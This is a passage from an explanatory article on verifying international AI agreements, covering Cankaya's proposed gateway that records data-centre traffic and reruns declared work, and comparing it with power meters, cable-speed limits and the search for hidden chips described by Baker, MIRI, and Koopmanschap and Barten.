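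The host would therefore record these conditions, along with the starting value for any random choices the model makes. Cankaya says the number of requests processed together is the only condition affecting rounding that changes during normal service, and it can be recorded as a single whole number. The rerun does not need the same type of accelerator if its software can reproduce the original order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using an emulator that is not yet efficient.

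One commenter on the online version called exact repeatability a much bigger demand than the paper implies, because every program involved has to behave identically each time and any update might break this. If the burden were high, developers would have a strong incentive to move their work to unmonitored computers. Cankaya replied that common programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the code for DeepSeek's V4 model does so even when the number of simultaneous requests changes. The commenter accepted this for models answering questions but not for training them.

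Training is harder to check because each step depends on all the earlier ones. Inspectors could rerun the stretch between two saved versions of a model, but the host would have to store many very large files. Cankaya would start by checking how hosts use finished models, and would audit new models after training until better methods are ready. This leaves a serious gap because many proposed agreements would limit training.

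### From a simulation to a working gateway

Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and a small software simulation, not a working device. The simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s. By their worst-case estimate, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would send out about 320 Gbit/s, roughly 8,000 times as much.

Speed is probably not the main obstacle. Banks and stock exchanges already use FPGA equipment to record very fast traffic, and the German stock exchange has installed 60 such devices. Cankaya estimates that the parts for monitoring 200,000 accelerators would cost about $885,000, even with 100 times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01% of the cost of a comparable data centre, but the estimate excludes the secure facility, guards and storage. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's storage of outgoing data for 100,000 accelerators would cost about €22.5 million, though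 they assume a very wasteful format.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. But in a later working paper, which cites research from June 2026, Cankaya writes that nobody has yet built the header-cleaning stage in fixed FPGA circuits. The closest precedent is a reprogrammed network switch from Rice University. It is harder to show that the checks between rival processors work against a skilled attacker, and that design still needs engineering tests and attempts to defeat it.

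The gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it, so the inspector needs to be sure that nothing leaves by another route. That means monitoring the cables, the outer walls, everyone who enters and any stray signals. Cankaya thinks engineers could keep hidden communication by such routes below a few thousand bits per second but should not expect to eliminate it. Permanent foreign monitoring inside a country's most valuable data centres might be harder to negotiate than the gateway itself.

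Training across several data centres would complicate this further, because the links between them carry far more data than users' questions and answers contain. One commenter suggested requiring the hashes of data leaving one monitored site to match those of data arriving at another. This is a good solution if both sites have gateways. Cankaya would record only random samples from such links, and expects future data centres to be large enough that the links will be mostly unnecessary.

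### Simple sensors outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside the chips. Two work from outside the chips, one by intercepting their data and the other by measuring physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one of the six could verify compliance by itself, but they expect that it will be possible to evade the technical ones until research makes substantial progress.

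The Secure Gateway Device and flexHEG intercept data. Neither can rely on simple sensors, because they have to process data at network speed. Someone also has to compare the results with the declared work.

Power meters are much simpler. A meter only has to measure voltage and current, and a computer as slow as the Apple II could record its readings. Both sides could inspect the whole device, or each could install its own. In the method Baker and colleagues describe, secure computers rerun samples of the declared work, and the inspector checks whether the declared work adds up to the total computing estimated from the meter readings.

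For example, suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatts and the declared work accounts for 97. The other 3 megawatts could run about 3,000 H100-class accelerators, at about a kilowatt each. But the gap could also come from an error in the estimate, since Baker and colleagues list predicting the power use of AI work as an unsolved problem. This makes the meter's reading hard to interpret, even though the meter itself is easy to trust. Metering would still help with the main weakness of sampling, because a secret training run uses electricity even if it sends nothing through the gateway.

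MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods suggests classifying work by its power use and network activity. Inspectors would first run sample jobs in a data centre to learn what permitted work looks like. MIRI also proposes limiting the speed of the links between groups of accelerators, because large training runs need very fast ones. Inspectors could enforce this limit partly through a simple check of which cables connect the groups. However, new training methods that need less communication would make the limit less effective.

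| Method | What it can show | Are simple sensors enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Gateway Device | Whether recorded traffic matches declared work | No, it needs fast processors and a place to rerun the work |
| FlexHEG | Whether accelerators followed agreed rules | No, it needs a complex processor |
| Power meters | How much electricity the accelerators use | Yes for the measurement, but not for interpreting it |
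| Limits on cables | How fast groups of accelerators can exchange data | Mostly, if inspectors can see all the cables |

All of these methods apply only to data centres the inspector knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing. Four of the eight proposals they compare include monitoring from outside the chip, always at known sites.

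Satellites can find data centres by their large cooling equipment if they use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones look much like ordinary buildings. If a state actively hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform $10^{26}$ operations. A state could therefore exceed a limit of that size within a year, even if every gateway and power meter at its declared data centres gave correct results.
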